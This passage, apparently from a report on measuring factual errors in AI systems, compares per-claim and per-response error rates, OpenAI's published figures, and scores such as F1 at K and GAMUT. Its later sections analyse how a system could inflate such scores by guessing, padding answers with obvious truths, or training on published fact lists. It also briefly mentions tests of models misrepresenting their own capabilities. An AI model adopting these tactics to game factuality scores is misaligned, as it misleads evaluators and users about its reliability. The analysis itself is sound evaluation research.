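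Checkers also disagree. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two of them on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One found 28.8% of the claims unsupported and the other 11.0%. At those rates, a response with ten independent claims would have a 97% or 69% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

A checker can make the opposite mistake and accept a false claim, which lowers the measured error rate. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 medical claims that an automatic checker had accepted. The study estimated from this sample that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. For example, one response gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline says 170. If such mistakes were independent, a response with 50 accepted claims would have an 80% chance of containing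 at least one.

Running the same checker several times is of limited help because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In simulations for *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a method that treated strongly correlated repeat judgments as independent underestimated the total error rate by 8 to 23 percentage points. Adding a different checker is more promising. Hobbs and Hinson count a contradiction only if two models from different providers agree on it, which produces fewer false alarms than their strictest model alone but also catches fewer unsupported claims.

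Another option is to count only claims that the evidence clearly contradicts. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, use this rule for news answers and tell raters to mark ambiguous claims as true. The choice greatly affects the per-response rate. In the financial test, 12.6% of the responses by Google's Gemini 4 Argon contained a hallucinated claim, but 69.6% contained a claim that was hallucinated or could not be verified.

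An evaluator could also require two flagged claims before failing a response. *Strategies for screening young stock for antibodies*, a study of a viral disease in cattle, found that requiring more positive animals before declaring a herd infected reduces false alarms but misses more infected herds. With 50 claims and a checker that wrongly flags 1% of true ones, the two-flag rule would reduce the share of flawless responses that fail from 39% to 9%. But even if the checker flagged every false claim, about 61% of responses with exactly one error would pass, although an any-error rule is meant to fail them.

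## What published error rates show when the denominators differ

When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes error rates per claim, per response or both. For one release it published enough detail to convert between them. The same improvement looks much larger or smaller depending on the denominator.

### The GPT-5 figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety documentation for its GPT-5 models, describes a test of factual accuracy on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse the web while answering, and OpenAI used a grading model, also with web access, to identify minor and major factual errors. OpenAI compared the fast gpt-5-main with its predecessor GPT-4o, and the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor o3.

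OpenAI charted three numbers for each model: the share of claims with an error, the share of responses with at least one major error, and the average number of correct claims per response. Together they also give the number of errors per response. If a share e of all claims is false and the average response has C correct claims, then:

claims per response = C / (1 − e)

errors per response = C × e / (1 − e)

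For GPT-4o, that is 6.8 / 0.871 ≈ 7.8 claims, of which 1.0 is false. The last two columns of the table use this calculation, which is only approximate if OpenAI averaged each response's error rate instead of pooling claims across responses.

| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | All claims per response | Errors per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
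| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 7.8 | 1.01 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 | 0.63 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 0.34 |

From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the share of claims that were false fell by 26%, errors per response fell by 38%, and the share of responses with a major error fell by 44%. OpenAI could truthfully have advertised any of the three figures. But the number of correct claims per response also fell, by 13%.

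About a third of the drop in errors per response came from gpt-5-main making fewer claims. If it had made 7.8 claims per response, like GPT-4o, it would have averaged 0.75 errors instead of 0.63. The figures don't show whether users missed the claims it left out.

Shorter responses explain much less of the improvement in the reasoning models. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of claims that were false fell by 65%, errors per response by 70%, and the share of responses with a major error by 78%, while correct claims per response fell by only 6%.

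### Why so few responses had a major error

The two error rates for gpt-5-thinking are almost the same, 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses, even though its average response makes 7.5 claims. If errors were independent, the formula from the previous section would predict at least one error in 29% of its responses. The other models show the same kind of gap:

| Model | Responses with any error, if errors are independent | Responses with a major error, as reported |
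|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 20.6% |
| gpt-5-main | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 29% | 4.8% |

The main reason is probably that the two rates count different errors. OpenAI included minor errors in the claim-level rate but only major ones in the response-level rate.

Clustering alone is an unlikely explanation. If every error were major, all of gpt-5-thinking's errors would have to fall in 4.8% of its responses, at about seven errors each. Unless those responses were much longer than average, nearly everything in them would be false. If errors were independent instead, the reported rate would mean about one error in seven was major. The likely explanation is a mixture of clustering and minor errors.

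What OpenAI counted also affects the size of the improvement. If errors were independent, the share of responses with any error would have fallen from 70% for o3 to 29% for gpt-5-thinking, a drop of 58%. That is smaller than the 65% drop in false claims, because a response with fewer errors still counts as wrong if any remain. The reported 78% drop in responses with a major error suggests that major errors became rarer faster than minor ones, although a change in how errors cluster could also explain it.

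All of these figures depend on the grading model. When OpenAI had people independently assess claims that the grader had extracted, they agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify errors that the people had missed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the 25% disagreement rate is still larger than the highest share of false claims for any of the four models, 12.9%. The comparison between models may still hold if the grader makes similar mistakes on each of them, but the absolute rates are less certain.

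OpenAI also tested the models on public prompts that ask for biographies or for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, but it reported only claim-level rates for these. It wrote that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer factual errors than o3, which here means that its share of false claims was less than a fifth of o3's. The number of errors per response could have fallen by more or by less, depending on how many claims each model made. The grader was o3 itself, so any leniency towards its own answers would have made the gap look smaller.

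### Later OpenAI releases

OpenAI published two different descriptions of GPT-5.2's factuality on the same day in December 2025. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. The system card, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), reported that GPT-5.2 performed on par with or slightly better than its predecessors.

The 30% comes from a test with web search and maximum reasoning effort, where the share of answers without errors rose from 91.2% to 93.9%. The share with errors therefore fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, the share with errors fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a reduction of about 6%.

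The system card has charts of both rates. According to AIgazine's news article on the card, *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made incorrect claims at rates of 1.1%, 1.5% and 0.8% of all claims, and 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% of their responses had a major error. The 8.8% for GPT-5.1 matches the launch post, so "without errors" in that post may have meant "without major errors".

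If AIgazine read the charts correctly, they also show that figures from different system cards are hard to compare. In August, gpt-5-thinking had errors in 4.5% of its claims and major errors in 4.8% of its responses. By December, the claim-level rate for GPT-5's reasoning version was 1.1%, down by three-quarters, while the response-level rate was 7.3%, up by half. The model may have changed, since OpenAI warns that it compares new models with the latest versions of older ones. Different prompts, a new grader or finer splitting of claims could also be responsible. Combining the claim rate from one card with the response rate from the other could therefore mislead readers about the model's progress.

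OpenAI published changes in both per-claim and per-response error rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, measured on conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. Taken literally, the 23% would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. OpenAI probably meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false, as in its wording for GPT-5.4, and the table uses that reading.

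| New model | Compared with | Drop in false claims | Drop in responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | 26% | 44% (major errors) |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | 65% | 78% (major errors) |
| GPT-5.2, per AIgazine | GPT-5.1 | 47% | 34% (major errors) |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | 33% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 23% | 3% |

The response-level improvement was larger than the claim-level improvement for both GPT-5 models and smaller for every later model in the table. OpenAI attributed this gap for GPT-5.5 to the model's tendency to make more claims per response. When errors are rare, the share of responses with an error is roughly proportional to the number of claims times the claim-level error rate, so a 23% lower error rate and a 3% lower share of affected responses imply 0.97 / 0.77 ≈ 1.26 times as many claims. On harder prompts, where many responses contain an error, a somewhat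 smaller increase would produce the same figures. Someone who reads whole responses would see an error almost as often as before, but would also get more correct information.

The gap between GPT-5.4's per-claim and per-response improvements can arise without longer responses. Suppose both models make ten independent claims per response, and the claim-level error rate falls from 15% to 10%, a drop of 33%. The share of responses with at least one error then falls from 80% to 65%, a drop of 19%, which is close to the 18% that OpenAI reported.

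With gaps this large, a headline about fewer "hallucinations" means little without the denominator. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* reports that reduction for questions about medicine, finance and law when the model could use the web, and a 19.7% reduction when it relied on its own knowledge. If 26.8% is the drop in hallucinated claims, the drop in responses containing at least one could be much smaller.

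### Tests built from known failures

The results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also depend on where the prompts came from. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that testing on conversations in which earlier models failed should give any new model a small edge. As an extreme example, suppose an older and a newer model each get 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong, including 40 that both get wrong. On a test of only the 100 questions the older model got wrong, its error rate is 100% and the newer model's is 40%, although the two are equally reliable overall. In practice, the older model would not repeat every mistake when asked again, so the advantage is smaller.

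In *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an August update to its ChatGPT models, OpenAI used three sets of prompts, made up of user-flagged failures, ordinary conversations that rely heavily on facts, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. It reported both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one, and this time the response-level rate was not limited to major errors. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reduced "factual error rates" by roughly 60% on all three sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by roughly 30% on the other two sets.

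Sol's reduction is more convincing because it was similar on all three sets, only one of which consisted of answers users had flagged. But OpenAI chose all three to be difficult and warned that the rates do not show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in normal use.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again used only user-flagged conversations. It replaced the claim-level rate with measures of whether a response contained any error and whether it repeated the specific error the user had flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at settings with very little reasoning.

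Checking for one known error has an advantage over counting claims, because a model can't improve its result by adding true statements. It can still avoid the error by not mentioning the subject. It could also correct the flagged mistake and make a different one, but the new error would still count in the response-level rate. Even together, the two measures don't show how many claims Astra made, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from shorter answers. OpenAI kept a test on user-flagged cases in its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

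### The changing figure for Astra

The launch post for Astra included a separate "hallucination" rate, which changed twice in about a day. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) traced the changes through archived copies of the page. The first copies, from the afternoon of September 3, listed 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. the figures were 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening they were back to 4.2% and 12.2%. Sol's rate is about three times Astra's in the first pair and almost five times in the second.

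OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. For a rate of 4.2%, noise of that size would be about as large as the rate itself. Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer at Snorkel AI, said it was not unusual for scores to shift in the final hours before a launch, and that companies should report what has changed when they revise scores.

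Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the change was noise without that number. The difference between 4.2% and 2% is about two items in a test of 100, which could easily be chance, but 220 items in a test of 10,000, in which case something about the test or the model must have changed. If the items were claims rather than responses, a reader would also need the number of responses, because errors in the same response may not be independent.

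The 4.2% figure may not measure mistakes about the world. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it in a table of alignment results, next to tests of whether the model evades restrictions. The post also describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. That is close to the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2%, which is 2.9, so the two results may well come from the same test. If so, the 4.2% measures false statements about Astra's own capabilities and has little to do with the error rates in the system card's factuality section.

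### Other rates with the same name

On tests of short questions, "hallucination rate" can refer to several more denominators, because a model may decline to answer. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used the term for the share of all questions that a model got wrong. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions from the first section, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly without web access, compared with 22% and 26% for the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. The models declined the rest. Three denominators give three quite different comparisons:

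| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 40% | 26% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 42% | 54% |
| Questions the model did not answer correctly | 89% | 33% |

The smaller model is better on the first and third rows and worse on the second.

The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis uses the denominator in the third row for its AA-Omniscience test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5 on that test, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the 43% of questions it didn't get right, or about 37% of all questions. Reading 86% as the share of its answers that were wrong would overstate that share by more than a factor of two.

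Developers also divide errors into different categories. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview separately for factual hallucinations, which are errors about the world, and "input hallucinations", which are errors about material the user supplied, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card. A rate that combined the two would depend on how many test prompts included such material.

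### A per-response study of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC led *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They judged each response as a whole, on criteria that included accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

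They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. The figure is 81% if less serious problems count. Significant sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of responses, and significant accuracy problems affected 20%. These shares add up to 51%, more than the 45% with any significant problem, so at least 6% of responses had both.

The 45% is a per-response rate, but it includes accurate answers with misleading citations, so it doesn't measure how often responses were false. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, by far the highest share of the four, mostly because of its sourcing. The 20% figure is more relevant to false statements. It is close to the 20.6% of GPT-4o responses in which OpenAI's grader found a major error, although the prompts, the judges and most of the systems were different.

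Because the journalists judged whole responses, their results can't be converted into a per-claim error rate.

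## Scores that also credit coverage

A system that answers every request for a biography of Marie Curie with "Marie Curie was a physicist" has a per-claim and a per-response error rate of zero. Some evaluators penalize such answers by combining precision and coverage in a single score. They can measure coverage by comparing the number of supported claims with a target, or by listing the facts a good answer should contain and checking how many the response supplies.

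### F1 at K

The best-known score of the counting kind is F1 at K. It comes from the automatic checker SAFE, and Song and colleagues adopted it for VeriScore. K is the number of supported claims that a response needs for full recall. If S of a response's T claims are supported, its precision is P = S/T, as before, and:

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1 at K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

Recall rises with each supported claim until the response has K of them, then stays at 1. F1 at K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A system's VeriScore is the average F1 at K of its responses.

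The Curie biography from the first section makes ten claims, nine of them true. With K = 20, it has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 9/20 = 0.45, so its score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.45 / 1.35 = 0.6. The one-line answer "Marie Curie was a physicist" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/20, so it scores 0.095. With an ordinary average of precision and recall, it would score 0.525.

The score can rank models very differently from precision alone. Song and colleagues tested 16 models with K = 32 on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long, detailed answers. GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 had the highest precision, 90.8%, but its responses averaged only about ten sentences, and it came 13th with a VeriScore of 64.7 out of 100. GPT-4o had lower precision, 85.4%, but came first with 86.7 because it wrote about 26 sentences per response.

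Amatya and colleagues found a more extreme case in a model trained with the FAITH method, which wrote biographies about three words long. It had the highest precision of the six models compared, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model. Its F1 at K, clearly the fairer score here, was by far the lowest, at about 0.04 against 0.37.

### When a guess pays

F1 at K gives systems a reason to say more, including things they are unsure of. As long as S is below K, recall is S/K and the formula simplifies:

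F1 at K = 2 × (S/T) × (S/K) / (S/T + S/K) = 2S / (T + K)

For the Curie biography this is 18/30, which is 0.6 again. Now suppose the system adds one more claim, which has a probability q of being true. The claim adds 1 to T in any case and adds 1 to S only if it is true, so the expected score becomes 2(S + q) / (T + 1 + K). This is an improvement if

q > S / (T + K)

The right-hand side is half the current score, so at a score of 0.6, an extra claim raises the expected score if it has more than a 30% chance of being true. For example, a guess with a 35% chance raises the expected score to 18.7/31, or 0.603. A guess would need more than a 90% chance of being true to lower the expected per-claim error rate.

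One guess hardly matters, but a system can make many. The table shows what happens on average if the system adds ten claims to the biography, each with a 35% chance of being true:

| | Original biography | With ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 20 |
| False claims | 1 | 7.5 |
| Per-claim error rate | 10% | 37.5% |
| F1 at 20 | 0.600 | 0.625 |

The biography now contains more than seven times as many errors, and its score has gone up.

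The score can't exceed 1, so the threshold can't exceed 50%. Until a response reaches K supported claims, adding any claim that is more likely true than false raises its expected score. The threshold is lowest for the worst responses. A response that scores 0.2 gains from any guess with more than a 10% chance of being true, so F1 at K encourages guessing most on the questions the system answers worst.

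The incentive to add claims changes abruptly at K. Once recall is 1, the score is 2S / (S + T), and an extra claim helps only if its chance of being true is higher than roughly the response's current precision. With K = 20, a response with 19 true claims out of 21 gains from adding a claim that is 47% likely to be true, while a response with 20 true claims out of 22 needs one that is about 91% likely.

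How much harm this does depends on what a system has left to say. A strong model that writes more about a familiar subject will mostly add true claims, as GPT-4o did in the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied. The danger is greater with obscure subjects. Even a response with a precision of 16%, ChatGPT's figure for the least-known people in the evaluation by Min and colleagues, can improve its F1 at K by adding more claims of the same quality. (If S/T is 0.16, the threshold S / (T + K) is always lower than 0.16.)

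### Choosing K

VeriScore sets K for each domain to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models tested. In the comparison of 16 models, K was 11 for ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, 26 for biographies and 32 for LongFact. The Curie biography would score 0.86, 0.50 and 0.43 with these values of K.

K can also decide which of two systems wins. Suppose a short answerer makes 10 claims per response, 9 of them true, and a long answerer makes 40, of which 28 are true:

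| K | Short answerer | Long answerer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The short answerer wins if K is 11 or less, and the long answerer wins if K is 12 or more. Because K is a median, adding a third system can change which of them wins, even if their own answers stay the same. If the third system makes 10 claims per response, K is 10 and the short answerer wins. If it makes 20, K is 20 and the long answerer wins.

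Something like this seems to have happened on FreshQA, a set of questions that mostly need short answers. The models that Song and colleagues tested wrote enough to raise K to 4. GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 averaged 1.7 sentences per answer with a precision of 68.4%, and scored 44.9. OLMo-7B, a small open model, had a precision of only 46.1% but averaged 3.6 sentences and scored 49.2. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1 at K penalizes concise answers if other models add a lot of extra information, and they call it debatable whether longer responses are always preferable.

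Amatya and colleagues measured how much K changes the scores of identical responses. In one pool of twelve models, the median for biographies was only 5 because five of the models were variants of FAITH, which gives very short answers. When they scored a single model on its own, the median was 29. The untrained model's F1 at K was 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29. The six models ranked in the same order on biographies at every K they tried, probably because all of them except FAITH write similar amounts. However, a method called FactGRPO had a small, statistically significant lead over the untrained model at K = 20 that was no longer significant when one additional training run moved K to 23.

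The argument for K is that nothing better is available for most questions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that nobody can list every fact an open-ended answer should contain, and it treats K as the number of facts the user wants. That would be a sensible target if evaluators asked users, but they use the median, which reflects how much the tested models wrote. *Beyond Precision* objects that this can't show how many facts a good answer needs, which depends on the question and on how much detail the user asked for.

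Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), who developed FactGRPO, also reject K. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, they call it a "semi-arbitrary constant" and report the number of supported claims next to precision instead. (They also complain that recall can exceed 1, which the cap in VeriScore's formula prevents.) With two separate numbers, a reader can see when a comparison involves a trade-off. Averaged over six benchmarks, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had lower precision than Qwen 2.5 32B, its counterpart without reasoning (38.3% against 51.4%), but supplied more supported claims (27.3 against 21.9). Which is better depends on the user. DeepSeek-R1 was worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both measures, which a reader can see without choosing a K. The drawback is that two numbers don't give a certifier a single pass mark.

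In a few tasks, the right K is known. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives models a set of claims and asks for a text that includes all of them and nothing else. K is then the number of claims in the set, and recall is the share of those claims that appear in the text. Checking for specific claims also fixes a more basic weakness of VeriScore's recall, which counts any supported claim, so that twenty true statements about Curie's clothes would earn full recall at K = 20.

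### Scoring against a list of facts

Evaluators of search systems used lists of required facts long before chatbots. In 2003, TREC, a series of evaluations organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included definition questions, for which a system had to return as many relevant pieces of information about a subject as possible. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) quotes the original procedure. An assessor listed "information nuggets" for each question, each a fact that a response either did or did not contain. The assessor then marked each nugget as "vital" if a good response had to include it, or "okay" if it was only good to have. The final score combined recall with a length allowance, so a response lost points for being too long.

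In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees explains why length was used in scoring. People agreed well enough on the basic concepts a definition should include for evaluators to compute recall. Precision was harder to compute, so they used the number of characters as a crude substitute, which still matched people's judgments of quality reasonably well. Precision is now easy to compute because language models can easily split a response into claims, but evaluators lack a list of what the response should have contained. The old length allowance still has one advantage over F1 at K, because an unnecessary sentence can lower the score even if it is true.

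TREC returned to nugget-based evaluation in 2024. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes how language models now write the nuggets, label each one vital or okay, and check each response against the list, all of which assessors once did by hand.

*Beyond Precision*, from April 2026, builds its list of facts for each prompt by retrieving documents through search, extracting facts from them with a language model, and merging duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it answers the prompt) and salience (how central it is to the topic). A fact's importance is the sum of the two ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it is at most 2 if they have equal weight. Plain recall counts every listed fact equally. Weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all listed facts.

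Suppose the list for Marie Curie has four facts: her two Nobel Prizes (importance 2), her discovery of polonium and radium (2), her mobile X-ray units (1) and her death in 1934 (1). The biography from the first section covers the first two, omits the third and gets the fourth wrong. Its plain recall is 2/4, or 50%, and its weighted recall is 4/6, or 67%.

The study tested six models on biographies, LongFact and LongForm, which is a set of instructions based on web documents. Recall was mostly low. The best model covered 10.9% of the listed facts for biographies and 8.5% for LongForm, even though the lists averaged only 10 to 11 facts. Recall on LongFact was much higher, between 30% and 44%. The models did better when only the few most important facts counted.

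The study's figures only partly support its conclusion that models are much better at precision than at recall. On LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Precision was also low (at most 14.1% for biographies), but a claim counted as supported only if the documents retrieved for that prompt confirmed it.

Extra length can add little coverage. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per response and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini's recall was only 1.8 percentage points higher (44.4% against 42.6%), and its precision was 10 points lower (28.6% against 38.6%). F1 at K would have credited every supported claim among the 22 extra ones, whether or not it was on the list, until the response reached K supported claims.

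### A sport with a complete record

A list built from search results may miss facts, so a low recall might result from a flaw in the list. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, avoids most of this problem by testing models on Formula 1 motor racing, where public timing data record every lap. Fixed rules turn the data into a list of the facts behind each strategic decision. For a driver's choice of tyres, the list includes the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the tyre types and the finishing position. Models received the data and a request to explain the decision, in English, Spanish or Portuguese.

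The most precise model did not have the best combined score in any of the three languages. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six models (88.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5), but it covered only 46% of the facts and came last on F1, here the harmonic mean of precision and actual recall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision (81.5%) but came first on F1 because it covered 84% of the facts. Its greater coverage came with more errors. Claude averaged 11.7 claims per response and grok averaged 4.3, so on average a Claude response contained about two claims that the data did not support, and a grok response contained about 0.5. A user who needs every fact would choose Claude, while one who can't check anything might prefer grok.

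Perhaps the models left facts out only because nobody had asked for them. Santillana therefore tried a second prompt in English that told five of the models to state every fact the data supported:

| Model | Recall, neutral prompt | Recall, "cover everything" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.56 |
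| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Santillana concludes that low coverage is not just a matter of prompting. That may be right, but most of the fall comes from grok, and without it the mean hardly changes (0.55 and 0.52). Grok supplied a third as many facts when told to supply all of them, which is strange. Santillana also warns that the program that extracts claims sometimes failed when it sent too many requests, and that the software then recorded zero coverage. This reversed a ranking until a rescoring fixed it. Someone should rule out a similar fault before reading much into grok's result. Precision rose or stayed the same for all five models under the second prompt.

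Even this list is complete only for the types of fact the rules cover. In one case, a model had to explain how a driver held off a rival for two laps. It named a teammate and said the driver's defence had affected the championship, but neither detail was in the data. The checker had no category for such claims, so the response got a perfect precision score.

### GAMUT

A fixed list also works badly for questions with many good answers. If a user asks which dishes contain a certain spice, two responses can name different dishes and be equally good. Xilun Chen, who was first author on the objection to K, later led a team that tried to solve this. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMUT, a test with 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A typical question asks what a dish is, what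 goes into it and how to prepare it.

Each question has a list of about 15 yes-or-no checks in three tiers. "Answer-Critical" checks cover what a correct answer must contain, "Valuable" checks cover what clearly improves it, and "Context" checks cover background. For a question whose answer is an open-ended set of seven dishes, one Answer-Critical check is whether the response names at least two of them. Seven Valuable checks, one per dish, give credit for naming more. Other checks test whether the steps of a process are in the right order. According to Chen and colleagues, 98% of the questions need more than a list of separate facts.

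A language model judges whether the response meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. The score for a tier is:

(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

The overall score gives the three tiers weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

A response that meets six of a tier's ten checks, partly meets one and misses three scores 6.5/10, or 0.65. If the system tries to supply one of the missing facts, the score rises to 0.75 if the fact is right and falls to 4.5/11, or 0.41, if it is wrong. The attempt therefore raises the expected score only if the system has at least a 71% chance of being right. In the Curie example, any guess with more than a 30% chance of being right raised the expected F1 at K.

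The results for four of the 14 models show how omissions and errors contribute to the score. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns are shares of all checks.

| Model | GAMUT score | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2 | 11.5 | 29.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 13.5 | 38.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 29.7 | 12.6 | 54.3 | 3.4 |
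| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13.7 | 27.3 | 10.6 | 50.7 | 11.5 |

Omissions were far more common than contradictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best score, missed seven times as many checks as it contradicted. Ranked only by contradictions, it would come behind Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o missed more than half of the checks. Some omissions came from failing to recognise the object in the photograph. When Chen and colleagues named the object in the question instead, Gemini's score rose to 73.7% and GPT-4o's from 34.2% to 56.5%.

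The "contradicted" column divides by the number of checks, so it is not an error rate for claims. A false statement about something that no check covers does not affect the score. If a response describes a dish perfectly and then invents a story about the chef who created it, it still gets full marks on GAMUT. A list of checks measures coverage well, but an evaluator who cares about falsehoods still has to check the claims that are not on it.

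### Who decides what belongs on the list?

The obvious objection to all these lists is that someone has to decide what goes on them, so a certifier who scores coverage is judging what is important as well as what is true. People can disagree about whether a short biography of Marie Curie must mention her mobile X-ray units, or whether a politician's biography must mention a scandal.

The objection also applies to F1 at K, because K is a judgment about how much a good answer should contain, made by taking the median across whatever models are in the test. A list at least lets outsiders see the judgment and dispute individual items. Voorhees's finding also suggests that people can agree on the basics of a definition, though they may not agree on the finer points of a long answer.

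Evaluators can reduce the effect of the remaining disagreements. If two experts disagree about a background fact, GAMUT's weights limit the effect on the score, because the whole Context tier normally counts for 10% of it. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) writes each nugget as a question with one or more accepted answers. A nugget can then require a response to explain why a treaty failed, for example, without requiring one particular explanation.

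Deciding which facts are important is harder to do neutrally. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes how language models now assign the vital and okay labels. Different rules for assigning importance give different results. In *Beyond Precision*, when only the top-ranked fact counted, models often had lower recall for the same responses if facts were ranked by relevance alone rather than by relevance and salience together.

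GAMUT's lists may favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, which researched and drafted them and also got the highest score. Chen and colleagues report that ordinary annotators could not improve on the drafts, so a small in-house team revised them in two rounds. When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Gemini as the judge, it produced the same ranking and gave Gemini the same 58.7%. This is good evidence that Gemini does not favour its own answers when judging, but it doesn't show that the lists are neutral, because both judges used the same ones. If Gemini tends to put the same facts in its lists and in its answers, any judge using those lists would give it a high score. Having a different model draft the lists for a few hundred of the questions would test this.

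Developers can also train a model to reproduce a list. Santillana trained several small models on explanations that a template generated from the racing data. They reached an F1 of about 0.98, well above every large commercial model in the study, and one had only a billion parameters. Santillana cautions that these models were imitating templates that state the key facts, and that the real test would be questions that don't fit the template. A certifier who publishes its lists, or the rules that generate them, should expect developers to train models on them.

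## Padding answers with obvious truths

A system can also lower its per-claim error rate by adding obvious truths that don't belong in a good answer. If f of a response's T claims are false, adding m true claims lowers the rate from f/T to f/(T + m). The Marie Curie biography makes ten claims, one of which is false. Adding forty claims like "Marie Curie had a name" lowers its error rate from 10% to 2%, but it still gives the wrong year for her death.

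| | Original | With 10 additions | With 40 additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Per-claim error rate | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| F1 at 20 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Errors per response | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains any error | Yes | Yes | Yes |

F1 at K rises most with the first additions, because recall stops rising at K supported claims. The last two rows don't change, because adding true claims doesn't remove any errors.

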